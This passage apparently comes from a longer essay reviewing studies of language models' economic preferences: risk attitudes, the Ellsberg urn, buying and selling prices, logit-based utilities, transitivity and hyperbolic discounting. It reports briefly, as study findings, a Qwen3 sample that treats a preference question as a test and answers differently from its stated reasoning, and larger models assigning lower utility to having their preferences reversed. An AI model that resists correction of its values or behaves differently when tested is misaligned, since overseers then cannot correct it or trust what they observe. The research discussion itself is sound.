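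This could mean that reasoning reveals a stable aim, or that it lets the model recognise an exercise and apply the formula. A sample of reasoning from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 fits the second explanation. Asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, the model wrote that it had no personal preferences as an AI and speculated about what the user was testing. Its reasoning ended with a decision to respond "Indifferent", but its final answer was "B", the $30 option. The sample shows that a model can treat such a question as a test with an expected answer, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

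The prompt can also change the model's attitude to risk. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3 almost never gambled when told to act afraid, and gambled more, even at unfavourable odds, when told to act angry. A utility function fitted to its choices under one of these prompts would not predict its choices under the other.

### An urn and a selling price

Tak and colleagues also gave the models a version of Ellsberg's problem. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 red and black balls in an unspecified proportion. Drawing red from either urn paid the same prize. Most models chose the urn with the known proportion almost every time, which Tak and colleagues describe as a much stronger aversion to unknown odds than people typically show. The version of Olmo 3 without reasoning seemed neutral between the urns, but its choices mostly depended on the order in which the options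 were listed.

Choosing the known urn does not by itself violate Savage's sure-thing principle. A model might believe that the unknown urn is less than half red. An experimenter could test this by making black the winning colour and checking whether the model still prefers the known urn. The model might instead consider the urns equally good and always break the tie the same way. The experimenter could test this by adding a dollar to the prize from the unknown urn.

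Qwen3's prices for ordinary objects are a more serious problem for consistency. Even with reasoning, it would sell an object for less than it would pay for it, whereas people usually ask for more. Other reasoning models showed a similar pattern. If a model acted on a buying price of $12 for a mug and a selling price of $9, a dealer could repeatedly sell it the mug and buy it back, making $3 each time.

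Tak and colleagues suggest that developers have trained the models to be so helpful that they name fair prices instead of prices that favor themselves. If so, the prices may not be valuations, and a model that was really trading might detect that it was losing money. An experimenter could test this by giving a model a budget and making it both offers.

### Reading preferences from token probabilities

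A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before choosing each token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. At the standard setting, the odds of answering "A" rather than "B" are

P(A) / P(B) = exp(logit of A − logit of B).

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) treat these scores as utilities, apart from their scale and any advantage from an option's position. They offered 12 models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and made the models answer with a single token. They read the scores directly for the seven models with public weights and relied mainly on repeated answers for the other five.

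They use "completeness" and "independence" differently from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Their "completeness" is the probability that the model answers with one of the permitted letters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens, which shows a failure to follow the format rather than a gap in its preferences. Their "independence" means that adding a third portfolio, worse than the other two, should not change the model's odds of choosing one of those two over the other.

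Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. The table gives some of the other scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Transitivity | Equal odds for identical portfolios | Same odds after adding a worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
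| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |

When the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position. The bias is harmless in that case, but it can also decide a choice between portfolios that are nearly equal. Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders to remove it before scoring transitivity. The high transitivity scores therefore apply to the corrected preferences, and someone who controls the order of the options could still influence individual choices.

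The last column seems to show that Gemma 4 is far less consistent than the small Llama, but the score also depends on how sharply a model distinguishes between options. If an added option changes the relative value of the other two by D, the score is

2 / (1 + exp(κ × |D|)),

where κ is the effect on the logit of one percentage point of return. Buchanan and Foster estimate κ at 0.039 for the small Llama and 1.482 for Gemma 4. If D is two points, Llama scores 0.96 and Gemma scores 0.10, although the change in value is the same. Working back from the published averages gives a change of roughly four points for Llama and slightly under two for Gemma. So Gemma's valuations may be the more stable of the two, even though its score is much lower.

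The wording of the question also affected the scores. When Buchanan and Foster rephrased the prompt in more neutral terms, the smaller Qwen3's transitivity score fell from 0.957 to 0.901, and the larger one's rose from 0.983 to 1.

All 12 models were averse to risk. Buchanan and Foster describe each by the function

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means more caution. Their estimates of β range from 0.0031 for the smaller Qwen3 to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 8% with a standard deviation of 30%. The first is worth 4.6 to Qwen3 and the second 5.0, so Qwen3 takes more risk for the higher return. Ministral values them at 3.6 and −3.0 and takes the safer one.

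The function is the average of a utility that rises with returns and then bends downward, so the models' choices fit expected utility theory. The choices also nearly fit a rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average return, because the square of the average return is usually much smaller than the variance on these menus. That rule violates independence, so a good fit to choices between portfolios doesn't show whether a model satisfies independence.

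Qwen3 was almost risk-neutral when it reasoned about Tak and colleagues' dollar bets, but risk-averse when Buchanan and Foster made it choose between portfolios without reasoning. The two tasks differ in several ways, so we can't say that reasoning caused the difference. But a model's attitude to risk on one kind of question may not predict its attitude on another.

### Whether stronger models are more consistent

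The coherence argument predicts that capable machines will choose as though they maximise expected utility. In *Utility Engineering*, models with higher exam scores had fewer cycles in their preferences and valued gambles closer to the average value of their outcomes. Reasoning improved compliance in Tak and colleagues' tests, and the larger models in both the Llama and Qwen3 families had higher transitivity scores. These results suggest that models become more consistent as they become more capable, at least on questionnaires.

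These results give less support to the argument's explanation, that capable agents avoid dominated strategies, because none of these models lost anything by answering inconsistently. Some small models may have failed because they misunderstood the question, as Olmo 3 apparently did with the urns. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have more similar utilities, and they suspect this is due to overlapping training data. Learning from the same texts might give models both similar values and a consistent way of ranking outcomes, whereas pressure to avoid dominated strategies would not by itself make agents want the same things.

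Developers can also train consistency directly. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned the small Llama to have a chosen attitude to risk, adding penalties for cycles and for favouring one position. Models trained towards β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045 reached 0.000087 and 0.00456 on portfolios they had not seen in training. They also became almost equally likely to choose either of two identical portfolios. But the more cautious model made cyclic choices in 5 of the 120 triples that could reveal a cycle, and its transitivity score fell from 0.994 to 0.958. A developer can evidently give a model a utility function for one narrow kind of choice without making it more capable in general.

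One of Mazeika and colleagues' results points away from consistent preferences. They asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and another sum after a delay of up to five years. In larger models, the value of delayed money followed a hyperbolic curve more closely and an exponential curve less closely. An agent with a hyperbolic curve may abandon its own plans. Suppose it values $1 in n months at 1/(1 + 0.1n) dollars now. It prefers $1,000 today to $1,080 in a month, which is worth only $982 to it now. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months, because their present values are $470 and $455. If it applied the same curve a year later, with delays measured from that date, it would change its mind and take the $1,000.

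The four conditions don't forbid this, because they concern preferences at one time. Mazeika and colleagues did not ask the models again later. But an agent that changed its plans like this could pay to swap the earlier sum for the later one and then pay to swap back. To avoid this loss, a capable machine would need to value delayed rewards differently or have some means of keeping to its plans.

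### From answers to conduct

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether fitted utilities predict more than answers of "A" or "B" by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the utilities capture more than a habit of choosing certain letters, although the questions were still hypothetical.

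The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when some of the forced choices were placed inside long software-engineering logs. They were also stable across seven languages and different labels for the options. A questionnaire can therefore give repeatable results in the middle of a task, but those results don't show whether the same utilities affect how the model writes the software.

A model's direct statements can also conflict with its fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although they say it may deny such preferences when asked outright. The ratio is a prediction from curves fitted to many separate comparisons, not an observed trade. The denial may be no better evidence, since developers train models to give acceptable answers to such questions.

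The same caution applies to the finding that larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. An agent that acted on this ranking might try to prevent such a change, but Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show current models actively resisting such interventions.
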